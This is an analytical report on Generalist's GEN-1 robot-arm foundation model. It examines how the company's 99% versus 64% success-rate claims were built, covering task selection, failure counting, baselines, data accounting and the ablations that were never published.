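# GEN-1's reliability and speed results compared with GEN-0

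## Generalist, its two models and the April 2026 announcement

GEN-1 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robot arms. Generalist, an American start-up, announced it on 2 April 2026, five months after introducing its predecessor, GEN-0, on 4 November 2025. Both are robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from broad data about physical activity and that engineers then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Factories have used robot arms since the early 1960s, mostly by keeping the surroundings fixed and programming the arm to repeat one exact motion. That method works well for welding a car body but poorly for handling a T-shirt or a cardboard flap, which changes shape whenever something touches it. Generalist wants its models to learn that sort of handling from examples.

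Generalist reported that GEN-1 succeeded in an average of 99% of attempts at tasks where GEN-0 had managed 64%. It also said that GEN-1 worked about three times as fast as the best earlier systems, and that each result needed only about an hour of data from the robot itself. The company showed robots repeating one task for long stretches without human help, including folding 200 boxes in a row, and called the success rates "production-level".

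### The company and the two releases

Pete Florence, Andrew Barry and Andy Zeng started Generalist in 2024. Florence, the chief executive, and Zeng came from Google DeepMind, where, according to Quartz (2026), Florence had contributed to RT-2, an early robot model built on vision and language. Barry, the chief technology officer, had worked at Boston Dynamics on Spot, a four-legged robot, and helped make it open doors. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), he said that Spot opened doors using a chain of hand-written controllers, one for each section of the movement. Generalist's models use a single trained network instead of such a chain.

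The firm has offices in San Mateo, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts. In June 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026). Generalist repeated the 99% figure in its funding announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*.

The November 2025 release was mainly an argument about scale. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company reported that its models improved predictably as it trained them on more recordings of physical work, much as language models had improved with more text. It measured the improvement as prediction error: how far the movement that the model predicted lay from the movement that came next in the recording. Once Generalist had adapted a model to a given set of tasks, the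 error followed a power law,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences in the first, general stage of training, $L$ is the error on task recordings kept out of training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Under such a law every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha_D}$. Size mattered as well. Networks with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion went on benefiting from more data.

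The formula does not convert prediction error into a share of finished boxes. A robot can make small errors throughout and still close the lid, or move accurately for twenty seconds and then fail at the last tuck. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which success rates rose with the amount of general training data. But the company later conceded that GEN-0's performance "was not sufficient to be used in commercial settings". In its April 2026 release, Generalist presented the same approach, with more data and computation and new algorithms, as good enough for some paid work. It did not publish GEN-1's parameter count.

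### How such a model comes to do a task

Generalist first collects data from people doing ordinary manual work. They wear a pair of cheap, light grippers made by the company, which record sensor data and the grippers' movements. (Barry calls the devices both "handheld" and "gloves".) Generalist's *Physical Commonsense* gives examples including knitting, peeling potatoes and painting miniatures. Finding wearers took some trial and error. Barry told Automated that the company mailed devices to people with instructions such as "Do your laundry", brought others into its offices, and later worked through partners with large workforces. Some wearers are employees who earn extra for wearing the device at their usual job. Others are paid to wear it while doing whatever they like, often at home.

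The more common way to gather training examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the session. Every hour of data requires an hour with a working robot, which makes large collections expensive. Generalist also argues that teleoperation yields poor examples. The operator feels little of what the robot touches and sees the result after a delay, so the movements are slow and stiff. Playing the recording back faster does not fix this, because objects still fall at the same speed. Generalist has an interest in this argument, since its business depends on the alternative, but the physics is right. Teleoperation does have the clear advantage that its recordings come from the same machine that will later do the work, whereas a person in gripper gloves has human arms, reach and joints.

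The collection grew quickly with wearable devices. In November 2025, Generalist reported a total of 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, equivalent to 57 years of continuous recording. These totals are roughly consistent, since 21 weeks at 10,000 hours a week would bring the total to about 480,000, and Generalist had said the weekly rate was rising.

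Pretraining, the general stage, uses this collection. The network processes stretches of recorded activity, and Generalist scores it on how well it predicts the next action from the sensor readings so far. Doing that across millions of activities requires some understanding of how objects slide, bend and resist. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* (2026) states that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters come from this training alone. Many other robot models begin as vision-language models, networks already trained on images and text from the internet, to which engineers then add robot actions. Barry told Automated that the company once tried removing the remaining 1% of GEN-1's parameters, that performance dropped, and that nobody has repeated the experiment since the data set grew.

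Generalist describes GEN-1 as "trained from scratch" because it did not start as an existing vision-language model. The phrase can mislead, because the April post also uses it for a different model in its success-rate charts. That model had no pretraining and was trained only on the task data. It is a baseline that shows how much pretraining contributes.

Pretraining produces a general model, which post-training then adapts to a particular robot and task. For each GEN-1 result, Generalist used about one hour of robot data to adapt the model to the arm and the task at the same time. Post-training can work by imitation, where the network learns to reproduce recorded examples, or by practice (reinforcement learning), where the robot attempts the task and the outcomes are used to adjust the network. Generalist lists learning from experience among GEN-1's ingredients, along with "multimodal human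 guidance", which it does not explain. It also does not state whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's practice time, which matters for estimating the cost of a new installation.

Barry's stories show what this stage involves better than the announcement does. Robots trained by imitation learn people's faults as well as their skills. When the people recording examples often missed an object and then grasped it again, the robot learned to miss first. A missing movement is easier to fix. One robot that had to press a hose into a foam pad lacked a small movement the task required. Barry spent about two hours recording that movement repeatedly and trained a model overnight, and the robot performed it the next day. He did not tell Automated which model this was, but two hours for a single correction suggests that "one hour of robot data" describes the size of a data set, not all the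 human effort behind a working task.

In most of Generalist's demonstrations, the robot is a pair of arms at a desk. A single network takes in camera images and other sensor readings and sends out movements in real time, as the company had already described in an early post, *Research Preview*. Engineers call this closed-loop control. If a box slips, the next images show its new position and the next commands change accordingly, whereas a pre-programmed arm would continue as if the box had not moved. Generalist has not published GEN-1's timing, but *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 100 actions a second and a video memory of 30 seconds for GEN-1's successor, released in August 2026.

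### Whether robots supplied any of the pretraining data

Generalist's posts appear to contradict each other on whether GEN-0's base model learned from robot data. In April 2026 the company wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had learned "without any robot data". Five months earlier, in the GEN-0 post, it had described its "robot data operations" as running on thousands of "data collection devices and robots".

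Some of this comes from loose vocabulary. *Physical Commonsense* uses "robot data" for recordings that people make with Generalist's handheld devices, apparently because the recordings are meant for robots. Generalist also used actual robots for work other than pretraining. Barry told Automated that in its first year the company built robots only to check that skills recorded from people would transfer to machines, and post-training has needed robots ever since. Elite Robots (2026), a manufacturer whose arms Generalist used, says that it supported data collection for GEN-1, which could equally refer to post-training. Barry attributed all half million hours to the wearable devices.

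So the later statement is probably accurate and the earlier one carelessly phrased. This rests on the company's word, because Generalist has published neither the data set nor a breakdown of it by source. Even if the recordings count as "no robot data", the people in them were working with something close to the robot's hands, not with bare hands. Generalist designs the wearable device and the robot's gripper together to resemble each other, and Barry said the company built its own grippers because it could find none on the market that matched its data collection. The resemblance makes the transfer to a robot in an hour less mysterious, and the result may owe something to the matched hardware as well as to the network. In July 2026 the company reported in *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* that it had extended GEN-1 to five-fingered hands, tongs and power screwdrivers, after further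 training with each.

### What Generalist means by "mastery"

In its April post, Generalist presents GEN-1 as the first general-purpose model to reach "mastery of simple physical tasks". It defines mastery as a combination of reliability, speed and improvisation. Reliability means succeeding repeatedly across different tasks and environments. Speed means how soon the task is finished, regardless of how fast the motors turn. Improvisation means recovering from situations that the training examples did not cover. Here the company borrows from the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. It adds that any judgement of mastery should consider how much data the task required.

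Generalist gives numbers only for reliability and speed. Its evidence for improvisation is a set of incidents, the strongest of which involves a robot placing a washer in a slot. When someone knocked the washer askew, the robot sometimes set it down and grasped it again, sometimes used the edge of the slot to turn it, and sometimes brought in its other hand. The company states that such behaviour lies "well outside the training distribution", but Barry told Automated that he could not prove this for the washer, because the data had grown beyond what anyone could watch. He did have proof for an early model that picked up a small bag with its right hand after training that had used only the left, because Zeng had watched every minute of the recordings for that task and found no right-handed example. The recoveries are visible in the GEN-1 videos, but it is an open question whether the robot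 was inventing them or drawing on something similar in half a million hours of human work.

Generalist's claim of mastery also becomes weaker later in the announcement. It first says that GEN-1 crosses the threshold, but later writes that the model "can begin to master" simple tasks and shows "early signs". Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that others would need higher rates or speeds to be useful. It also says that improvisation can be a liability, since a robot that finds its own way to a goal may do something its owner did not want.

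### Where the results appeared, and who could check them

Generalist ran the tests itself and published the results in a post on its own blog, with videos and a few charts. Its suggested citation for GEN-1 is to that post. Barry said that the company chooses its benchmarks from work that businesses already pay people to do, sometimes with a partner's actual parts, but runs the tasks in-house. Trade coverage added no measurements. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the figures to the company throughout. Elite Robots, a supplier with its own product to promote, cited the runs of blocks and boxes in a press release.

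In March 2026, the month before the announcement, Generalist ran GEN-0 live at Nvidia's GTC conference. A robot packed boxes during all exhibition hours, and staff prodded it with a hockey stick to show that it could recover. Generalist's account of the event, *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, includes no count of successes and failures. GEN-1 was available to "early access partners" from the day of the announcement, and other interested companies could email Generalist. By November 2026, the company had a waiting list for GEN-1.5.

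Even a partner with access would be testing more than a trained network. Generalist writes that GEN-1 is more accurately called a "system" than a model, because much of its performance depends on components around the weights (the trained parameters), such as the software that runs the network in real time and the methods that tune it to each task. The company also reworked the low-level controls so the arms move more smoothly and precisely. The 99% figure therefore applies to the whole system as Generalist set it up, on its own grippers and in its own offices. The same weights could do better or worse on another firm's equipment.

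## What the 64% and 99% averages contain

Generalist's 64% and 99% averages appear to cover only three tasks. The company filmed GEN-1 doing six jobs in long runs, but it gives success rates to compare for only three of them: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. For each, it reports rates for GEN-1, GEN-0 and the from-scratch baseline, which learned from the task data alone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates.

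| Task | From-scratch baseline | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Failures per 1,000 attempts, GEN-0 → GEN-1 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% | 500 → 10 | 50-fold |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% | 190 → 10 | 19-fold |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% | 380 → 10 | 38-fold |
| Mean of the three | 19% | 64.3% | 99% | 357 → 10 | 36-fold |

The bottom row of the table matches the averages of 19%, 64% and 99% that Generalist published. The company does not state which tasks it averaged, but they are probably the ones in the table, since a different set would be unlikely to give both 19% and 64%. The match also suggests that Generalist gave each task equal weight, however often it ran each one. The other three jobs in the videos (kitting auto parts, folding T-shirts and packing blocks) have no comparative rates and do not seem to be included in the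 averages.

GEN-0's 64% average depends heavily on which three tasks it covers. It would be 71.5% without vacuum servicing and 56% without box folding. The 64% therefore describes GEN-0 on this mix of tasks and does not estimate its chance of succeeding at a fourth. The order of difficulty also depends on the model. The from-scratch baseline did best at packing phones, by a wide margin, whereas GEN-0 did best at folding boxes.

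### Why failures are the better thing to count

A robot with a 98% success rate fails twice as often as one with a 99% success rate, while near 50%, gaining one point removes only one failure in fifty. After each failure, someone has to pull out the jammed box, clear the table and restart the robot. Once success rates approach 100%, the failure rate is therefore a better guide than the success rate to how much attention a robot needs.

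If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the success rates of GEN-0 and GEN-1, failures fall by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - s_0}{1 - s_1}$$

The success rate for box folding rose by only 18 points, the smallest gain of the three tasks, but the failure rate fell from 19% to 1%, a factor of 19. A person supervising GEN-0 would have had to deal with about one box in five, compared with about one in a hundred for GEN-1.

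GEN-1's failure rate is so small that a slight change in it would change these ratios a lot. If Generalist rounded to the nearest whole percent, GEN-1's measured success rate could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, and the improvement in vacuum servicing anywhere from 33-fold to 100-fold. Generalist also writes in its post that GEN-1 exceeds 99% on several tasks, in which case 50, 19 and 38 would be underestimates. If Generalist made few attempts, luck could change the ratios more than rounding does.

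### What the three tasks involve

To fold a box, the robot starts with flat cardboard, which resists bending and springs back when released. It usually has to hold one panel in place with one hand while folding the next with the other, and fit any tabs into their slots. The flap reopens if the robot presses too lightly, and pressing too hard or in the wrong place leaves unwanted creases.

Packing a phone into its case depends more on accuracy. The phone is rigid, which may be why even the from-scratch baseline reached 42%. GEN-0 performed a similar task at the GTC conference, and Generalist's account of that demonstration says that the parts of the box fit together with little room for error and that the paper and cardboard pieces crumple easily. A robot can therefore damage the package by gripping too hard, even if it places everything correctly.

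Generalist does not list the steps in servicing a robot vacuum, but such work normally involves removing and refitting parts such as brushes, pads or a dust bin, each with a catch or seat that the robot must find and press properly. Long sequences are hard for robots because each step adds a chance of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the job has five independent, equally reliable steps and that all must succeed. A 50% success rate for the whole job then means about 87% for each step, or roughly one failure in eight. A 99% success rate for the whole job means 99.8% for each step, or about one failure in 500.

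A commentator in the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* thought that vacuum servicing, kitting and block packing were not especially complex, but knew of no other model with such a range on simple, dexterous tasks. The averages cover a narrower range because they exclude the three jobs that have no comparative rates.

### What counted as a success

A success rate is the share of attempts that meet some definition of a finished task, and Generalist has not published its definition for any of the three.

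Partial credit is probably the smallest concern with these averages, because Generalist uses the term "success rates", which in robotics usually means that an attempt either passes or fails. Some other developers do give partial credit. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that when Nvidia presented its robot model GR00T 2 in November 2026, it said a measure of task progress had risen from 50% to 70% across 72 tasks on real robots. Progress of 70% might mean that the robot finishes seven tasks in ten, or that it usually gets most of the way through a task and then stops.

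Damage and poor finish are harder to rule out. A folded box can have a crushed corner, and a phone in its case can have scratched glass. A vacuum part can look seated without having latched, and nobody would notice that from a video. If GEN-1 folded 990 boxes out of 1,000 and 30 of those had a dented edge, an inspector who ignored dents would record a 99% success rate. Rejecting the dented boxes would lower the rate to 96% and raise the number of failures from 10 to 40.

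Loose scoring would also raise GEN-0's success rate, so it is unlikely to explain the rise from 50% to 99% on its own. The scoring matters more to a buyer who wants to know what 99% would mean for their own product. Near the end of its post, Generalist calls the definition of success in robotics "ultimately user-defined" and adds that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. By that standard, a count of finished boxes is incomplete unless it also covers crushed boxes and anything else the robot knocked over. Generalist does not say whether its count included these.

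Generalist mentions no time limit in connection with the success rates, so it is also unclear whether an attempt could fail for taking too long. Without a limit, a robot can reach a high success rate by retrying. If each grasp has a 70% chance of working, independent of earlier tries, a robot allowed four tries will get hold of the object 99.2% of the time. Many buyers would accept those retries from a robot working overnight with nothing waiting on it, but on a production line the third and fourth tries might hold up the next station.

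### Slips that the robot corrected itself

The time limit matters because GEN-1 often recovers from its own mistakes. It also recovered when someone knocked a washer askew during a car-part kitting job. Most people would call it a success if the washer ends up in place, and Generalist almost certainly does too. It presents such recoveries as one reason its models are reliable. But Generalist has published no success rate for kitting, so this example illustrates how a recovery works, not how many there were in the vacuum, box and phone tasks.

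Counting recoveries as successes is reasonable, but it means that two quite different robots can earn the same score. If a robot slips in a share $s$ of its attempts and recovers from a share $r$ of those slips, its failure rate is

$$f = s(1 - r)$$

A robot that slips once in 100 attempts and doesn't recover has the same 1% failure rate as one that slips 20 times and recovers from 19 of the slips. The second robot takes longer on average and handles the goods more roughly. It also needs room to recover, so a tighter workspace or a more fragile part could make it fail much more often. But it has shown that it can recover from slips, while nobody knows what the first robot would do if someone bumped the table. Publishing the number of slips as well as failures would let a buyer tell the two apart.

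### How Generalist chose the tasks

Generalist concedes that some of the tasks it tried fell short of 99%, but it does not say which, how many or by how much. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether nearly all attempted tasks reached 99%, or half, or a fifth. The answer would greatly affect what the average means. If Generalist had tried six tasks and scored 99% on three and 90%, 80% and 70% on the others, the average would be 89.5% over all six but 99% over the best three.

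Generalist does not say whether it picked the three tasks before or after seeing the results. If it picked them afterwards because they had reached 99%, their average was bound to be 99%. The figure is much stronger evidence of what GEN-1 can do with a new job if Generalist picked the tasks beforehand. Barry said the company's benchmarks come from work that businesses already pay for, which explains what Generalist tries but not which results it decides to publish.

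In November 2025, Generalist tracked prediction error on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food, and showed how more pretraining affected each one. GEN-1's success rates on all 16 sets, high or low, would have been more informative than three results of 99%.

Generalist had already reported success rates of up to 99% "in certain cases" in its November post, when it combined large-scale pretraining with plenty of task-specific data. Its best models at that time used more than 550 hours of such data, pooled across tasks, while each GEN-1 result used about one hour of robot data. The earlier 99% was the best of several results, whereas GEN-1 reached 99% on average, so the advance is in repeating the result across tasks with far less data.

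### Test details that Generalist did not publish

The most basic omission is the number of attempts behind each rate. A rate of 99% could come from 99 successes in 100 attempts or from 990 in 1,000, and the larger test would be much better evidence. Generalist's charts for GEN-1 also have no error bars, so readers cannot infer the number of attempts from them. Other developers publish these counts. For one set of GR00T 2 results, 易 reports 97 or 98 successes in 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toy. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison based on 1,800 real-world attempts.

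Generalist also doesn't say how much the objects and their starting positions varied. A robot that always picks up the same model of box from the same spot has an easier job than one that handles three sizes lying at odd angles, but both could score 99%. Rivière and Denain found that many robot demonstrations appear to depend on controlled setups, a narrow range of objects and heavy resetting between attempts. They advise readers not to assume that a robot can cope with new conditions unless someone has tested it. Their warning is about the whole field and isn't evidence that Generalist's tests were easy, but GEN-1's 99% applies only to the boxes, phones and vacuums used in those tests.

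The company does not describe the failures. One failed attempt in a hundred might leave a half-folded box that the robot can push aside, or a phone on the floor. Either failure would result in the same 99% success rate, but a factory would treat them very differently when deciding whether that rate is enough.

Generalist does not say who scored the attempts or whether the scorers knew which model they were watching. For its November 2025 results on real robots, it ran blind comparisons, which keep people from setting up easier starts for the model they favour or judging it more kindly. It also plotted those results with standard errors, which estimate how much chance might have affected them. Generalist mentions neither blinding nor standard errors in its April post. Blinding would have been difficult because GEN-1 works so much faster than GEN-0 that anyone watching could tell them apart,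 but scorers could still have judged photographs of the finished boxes without knowing which model had folded them.

Later publications have not supplied the missing details about GEN-1. When Generalist introduced GEN-1.5 in August 2026, it did give the number of tasks and the spread of the results. It reported average success over ten short tasks of 59% (standard deviation 10 points) after a single demonstration and 83% (standard deviation 9 points) after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Those rates are lower than GEN-1's because the test measured quick learning, with far less preparation. The same post repeats the "99%+" for GEN-1 without adding detail about how Generalist measured it. None of the posts listed on the company's website in November 2026 is a fuller test report on GEN-1.

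### How the figure changed in the press

Some accounts presented a result from three tasks as a general property of the model. The headline of Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) does not limit the figure to particular tasks. A summary on longform.social lists five of the long runs, including T-shirts and blocks, and applies "about 99% success rates versus 64%" to all of them. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* names T-shirt folding as one of the tasks at 99%. Generalist published a run of 86 T-shirts but no success rate for them, and it gave no GEN-0 figure for either shirts or blocks.

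These mistakes are easy to make because Generalist refers in its opening paragraph to "tasks where previous models achieve 64%" without saying how many there were, and the averages appear after videos of all six jobs.

SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) makes a smaller error when it says that some "complex tasks" fell short. Generalist did not describe those tasks as complex, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, some may have been as simple as folding a box. Other outlets were more careful. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported 99% on "certain tasks", and The Robot Report linked the figure to the tasks on which earlier models had achieved 64%.

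## Whether GEN-0 is a fair baseline and what produced the gain

The rise from 64% to 99% is between two of Generalist's own systems, and the announcement gives no other developer's success rates on the three tasks. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* found only one direct comparison with another laboratory in the announcement, on box-folding speed. The significance of the rise therefore depends on which version of GEN-0 Generalist tested and how well it prepared that version for the tasks.

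### Which GEN-0 Generalist tested

In a note to its phone-packing chart, Generalist calls the comparisons "apples-to-apples" and says they use the November 2025 version of GEN-0. It also says it showed a GEN-0 model "with additional advances since November 2025" doing a similar task at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026 (the note mistakenly gives the year as 2025). So Generalist already had an improved GEN-0 when it announced GEN-1, but it published no success rate for the improved version.

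The gain could be considerably smaller if measured against the improved March version. If that version packed phones successfully 90% of the time, failures fell tenfold between March and April, not 38-fold. If it succeeded 95% of the time, they fell fivefold.

The November version is still a reasonable baseline for measuring five months of progress, because it is the one Generalist had described in public. Barry made the same comparison to Automated, "66% to 99% in five months", though he misremembered the first figure by two points. The November version is less useful for identifying what changed between the last GEN-0 and the first GEN-1. Some of the advances in the March model probably also went into GEN-1, so GEN-0 and GEN-1 may be part of a fairly continuous series of improvements.

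GEN-1 has also kept changing. By July 2026, Generalist was pretraining it on recordings from about 9,000 variations of hands and tools. Samantha Castellanos, the company's founding mechanical engineer, said the model was improving "on a weekly and almost daily basis" (Mitchell, 2026, *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*). A customer who tests GEN-1 now is therefore unlikely to be testing the April model.

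### The live demonstration in March 2026

The GTC demonstration is the only public evidence about the improved GEN-0. About a month beforehand, Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, asked Generalist to run its model on a new machine that Generalist had never worked with, a pair of arms on a wheeled base. The machine was doing the demonstration task two days after it arrived at Generalist's Boston office. Generalist then shipped it to San Francisco, where it packed its first box within a day, and staff had three full working days for final preparation.

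The task was to package a smartphone. Universal Robots (2026) called this the first public demonstration of Generalist's models and said the arms worked autonomously. Wessling (2026) reported in *3 robotics trends from NVIDIA GTC 2026* that, according to Florence, the robot ran live for four days.

This is good evidence that GEN-0 could move quickly to a new machine and a new room. Generalist collected no data in the exhibition hall and reports that the robot performed there just as it had in the office. Barry told Automated that when a visitor to another demonstration asked what would happen in the dark, staff switched off the lights and the robot's behaviour did not visibly change.

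The demonstration does not provide the missing success rate, because neither company published how many phones were packed or how often staff stepped in. A robot can run throughout a conference's opening hours and still fail often if someone clears the table after each failure.

The March version nonetheless probably succeeded well over 62% of the time. According to Generalist, GEN-1 packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, so GEN-0 took about 43 seconds. At that pace a robot could make about 83 attempts an hour, and at a 62% success rate it would fail about 32 of them. The GTC task involved more parts and probably took longer, but even at two minutes per phone the robot would have failed about 11 times an hour. A company would be unlikely to show that many failures to a crowd for four days. If so, the GEN-0 shown at GTC was better than the one in Generalist's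 charts.

### What GEN-0 could do with more task data

GEN-0's score also depended on how much task data it had. Generalist tested this in a November 2025 experiment, which gives a quite different impression of the model than the 64% average does.

Generalist pretrained several copies of the model on different amounts of data, post-trained them on recordings of particular tasks, and compared them head-to-head on real robots in blind A/B trials. Some copies received only 5.6 hours of task data, about 1% of what the company had. The best models were trained on the full pretraining collection and all of the more than 550 hours of task data.

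The company also made sure that the pretraining and task recordings did not overlap. Different people made them in entirely different places. Otherwise, a model with more pretraining might have done better simply because its pretraining data already included the test tasks.

With 5.6 hours of task data, average success rose as pretraining increased. Success peaked at 99% with full pretraining and ample task data, so GEN-0 could match GEN-1's headline figure on at least some tasks when given enough examples. Its 64% average in April was for three tasks with whatever preparation it received there, and more task data might have raised it.

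Much of GEN-1's advance may thus be that it needs less data. Generalist reports that in some tests GEN-1 equalled GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps (the small adjustments that training makes to a network). In an essay on its methods, Generalist also defines progress partly as raising performance while steadily reducing the amount of robot data allowed for each task. It says the technology would become widely useful in business if it reached a success rate above 99% with about an hour of robot data, across a broad range of tasks.

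The 550 hours covered many tasks, so they can't be compared directly with GEN-1's one hour per task. In a related experiment, Generalist post-trained its models on 16 sets of tasks at once. If the robot trials used the same 16 sets, 550 hours comes to about 34 hours per set, and 5.6 hours to about 21 minutes. GEN-1's one hour per task would then be about a 34th of the larger amount and three times the smaller one. This comparison is rough, because each set may have contained several tasks and the three April tasks may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones.

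### What "one hour of robot data" counts

The saving also depends on what Generalist counts as robot data. The hour could be all the data GEN-1 received about a task, or only the part recorded on a robot, in addition to many hours of recordings of people doing the same job.

Castellanos described the second arrangement when she explained how Generalist taught GEN-1 to use new hands and tools in July 2026. Mitchell reports that the company first collected two to 80 hours of human recordings for each task. It trained the model on these, then ran it on a robot and recorded the results, which added four to 80 minutes of robot data. The vegetable peeler needed two hours of human recordings. For a tape dispenser, Castellanos collected about 50 "perfect episodes" on the robot, four minutes in all, and the robot could then do the task up to ten times in a row.

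If Generalist prepared the April tasks in the same way, "one hour of robot data" would be true but leave out most of the recorded work. Eighty hours is two working weeks for one person. But unfamiliar tools may need more human recordings than Generalist's standard grippers do. Generalist also writes in the April post that when GEN-1 adapts, it is adapting to the robot and the task together "for the first time", which would be an odd description if the model had already trained on hours of people doing that task. The post does not settle the question, so a buyer should ask for the total hours of both robot data and human recordings.

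A target based only on robot data also lets a developer improve its figures by moving work from robots to people. That can be a real saving, but someone still has to pay for those people's time and arrange for them to handle the customer's products.

Practice time raises a similar problem, because Generalist says GEN-1 learned partly from its own attempts. If the hour includes this practice, GEN-1 learned very quickly, since an hour allows at most 300 folds at its final speed of about 12 seconds per box. If the hour includes only demonstrations, the practice was additional and could have lasted anywhere from minutes to weeks.

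Castellanos's phrase "perfect episodes" also suggests that Generalist may count only the robot recordings it keeps. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a robot that succeeds half the time has to run for about two hours to produce one hour of good recordings. Someone also has to reset it after the failures. The hour would then be the size of the final data set, and installation would take longer for both the robot and the person supervising it.

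### Whether GEN-0 had the same preparation

Generalist says it "finetuned" GEN-0 on the three tasks but does not say how. Its November post described supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. For GEN-1, it also lists new post-training techniques, reinforcement learning and human guidance. Most likely, GEN-0 learned by imitation alone, while GEN-1 also learned from its own attempts. If so, the comparison would be "apples-to-apples" in the tasks, and perhaps in the amount of task data, but not in the training method.

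The comparison would still be honest, because a customer choosing between the two systems wants to know how each performs with the training that comes with it. But the 35-point gap would not measure how much better GEN-1's pretrained network is than GEN-0's.

The comparison also depends on how much effort went into each model. Castellanos's first attempt to teach GEN-1 to use the power screwdriver failed, and she told Mitchell that she had not trained it for long enough. After more training steps, it worked very well. If that first attempt had been the baseline in a published comparison, the model would have looked incapable of a job it could learn. Developers spend more time tuning a new system than an old one, and Generalist has not published how long it trained either model on the April tasks or how many settings it tried.

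### What the from-scratch baseline isolates

The April results compare GEN-0 with a version of it trained from scratch, and the two seem to differ only in pretraining. If Generalist otherwise treated them alike, the gap between them measures what pretraining contributed. GEN-0 led by 68 points in folding boxes, 48 in servicing vacuums and 20 in packing phones. Pretraining clearly helped, though least with the phones, which are rigid.

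This result applies to GEN-0's pretraining at one level of task data. Generalist gives no score for a GEN-1 without pretraining, so nobody outside the company knows how well GEN-1 would perform with only its practice and other improvements. A large network that starts with no knowledge has little chance of learning a job from an hour of examples. A smaller network built for one task, or the same network with a hundred hours of examples, might do much better than 19%. The baseline shows only that this network needed pretraining under these conditions, not that a specialised robot would fail.

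The share of the improvement that appears to come from pretraining also depends on whether we measure successes or failures. Pretraining raised average success from 19% to 64%, which is 45 of the 80 points between the baseline and GEN-1. But it cut failures from 81 per 100 attempts to about 36, a factor of only 2.3, and the changes between GEN-0 and GEN-1 then cut them by a further factor of 36.

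### Why two scores cannot divide the credit

Generalist attributes GEN-1's progress to more data and computing power, "accelerated by algorithmic advances". It changed many things at once between GEN-0 and GEN-1. The table lists the main changes, how each could plausibly raise success, and a test that would isolate its effect. The company has published no such test for GEN-1.

| Change | How it could raise success | Test that would isolate it |
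|---|---|---|
| More pretraining data and computing power, with more efficient training | The model predicts better how objects will move | Post-train GEN-0's base network with GEN-1's methods |
| Reinforcement learning and other new post-training | The robot drops habits that lead to failure | Post-train GEN-1 by imitation alone |
| Human guidance | People correct the robot where it tends to fail | Repeat the training without guidance |
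| New inference methods, which govern how the network runs on the robot | The robot reacts sooner to a slip | Run GEN-1 with GEN-0's inference software |
| Smoother low-level control | The arms overshoot and crumple less | Run GEN-0 with the new controls |

Five changes, each either present or absent, make 32 possible systems. Generalist reports scores for two of them, GEN-0 with none of the changes and GEN-1 with all five. Five more tests, each removing one change from GEN-1 (called ablations), would show which removals lower its scores most.

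The scores of 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1 don't show how much of the gain came from the larger pretraining run. If GEN-0's base network scored 95% with all of GEN-1's other improvements, most of the gain would have come from those improvements, and the larger pretraining run would have added the last few points. If it scored 70%, the new base network would look essential.

The changes probably also depended on one another. Reinforcement learning works best when the robot succeeds often enough to learn which actions lead to success. At servicing vacuums, the from-scratch baseline succeeded about once in 50 attempts and GEN-0 once in two, so an hour of practice would have given GEN-0 about 25 times as many successes to learn from. When one improvement makes another more effective, an ablation would show a large loss from removing either one, so the total gain can't be divided neatly between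 them.

Generalist had found signs of such a connection before GEN-1. For its November post, it trained models on eight pretraining collections and compared them on ten sets of long tasks. Their prediction errors differed by less than 5% within each group of tasks. But some models that were worse at predicting the next action retained several distinct ways of acting. The company writes that this can help later reinforcement learning, presumably because the model then has more alternatives to try. The experiment also shows that Generalist can vary one part of training and report the effect.

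The growth in data alone seems too modest to account for a 36-fold fall in failures. GEN-0 trained on 270,000 hours of recordings and GEN-1 on more than 500,000, about 1.85 times as many. Under the power law that Generalist fitted to GEN-0, this multiplies prediction error by

$$1.85^{-\alpha_D}$$

The error falls by 6% with an exponent $\alpha_D$ of 0.1, chosen for illustration, and by 17% with 0.3. A small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal if the robot had been narrowly missing a slot. Still, it would be surprising if more recordings produced most of GEN-1's improvement while the new training methods, practice and controls contributed little.

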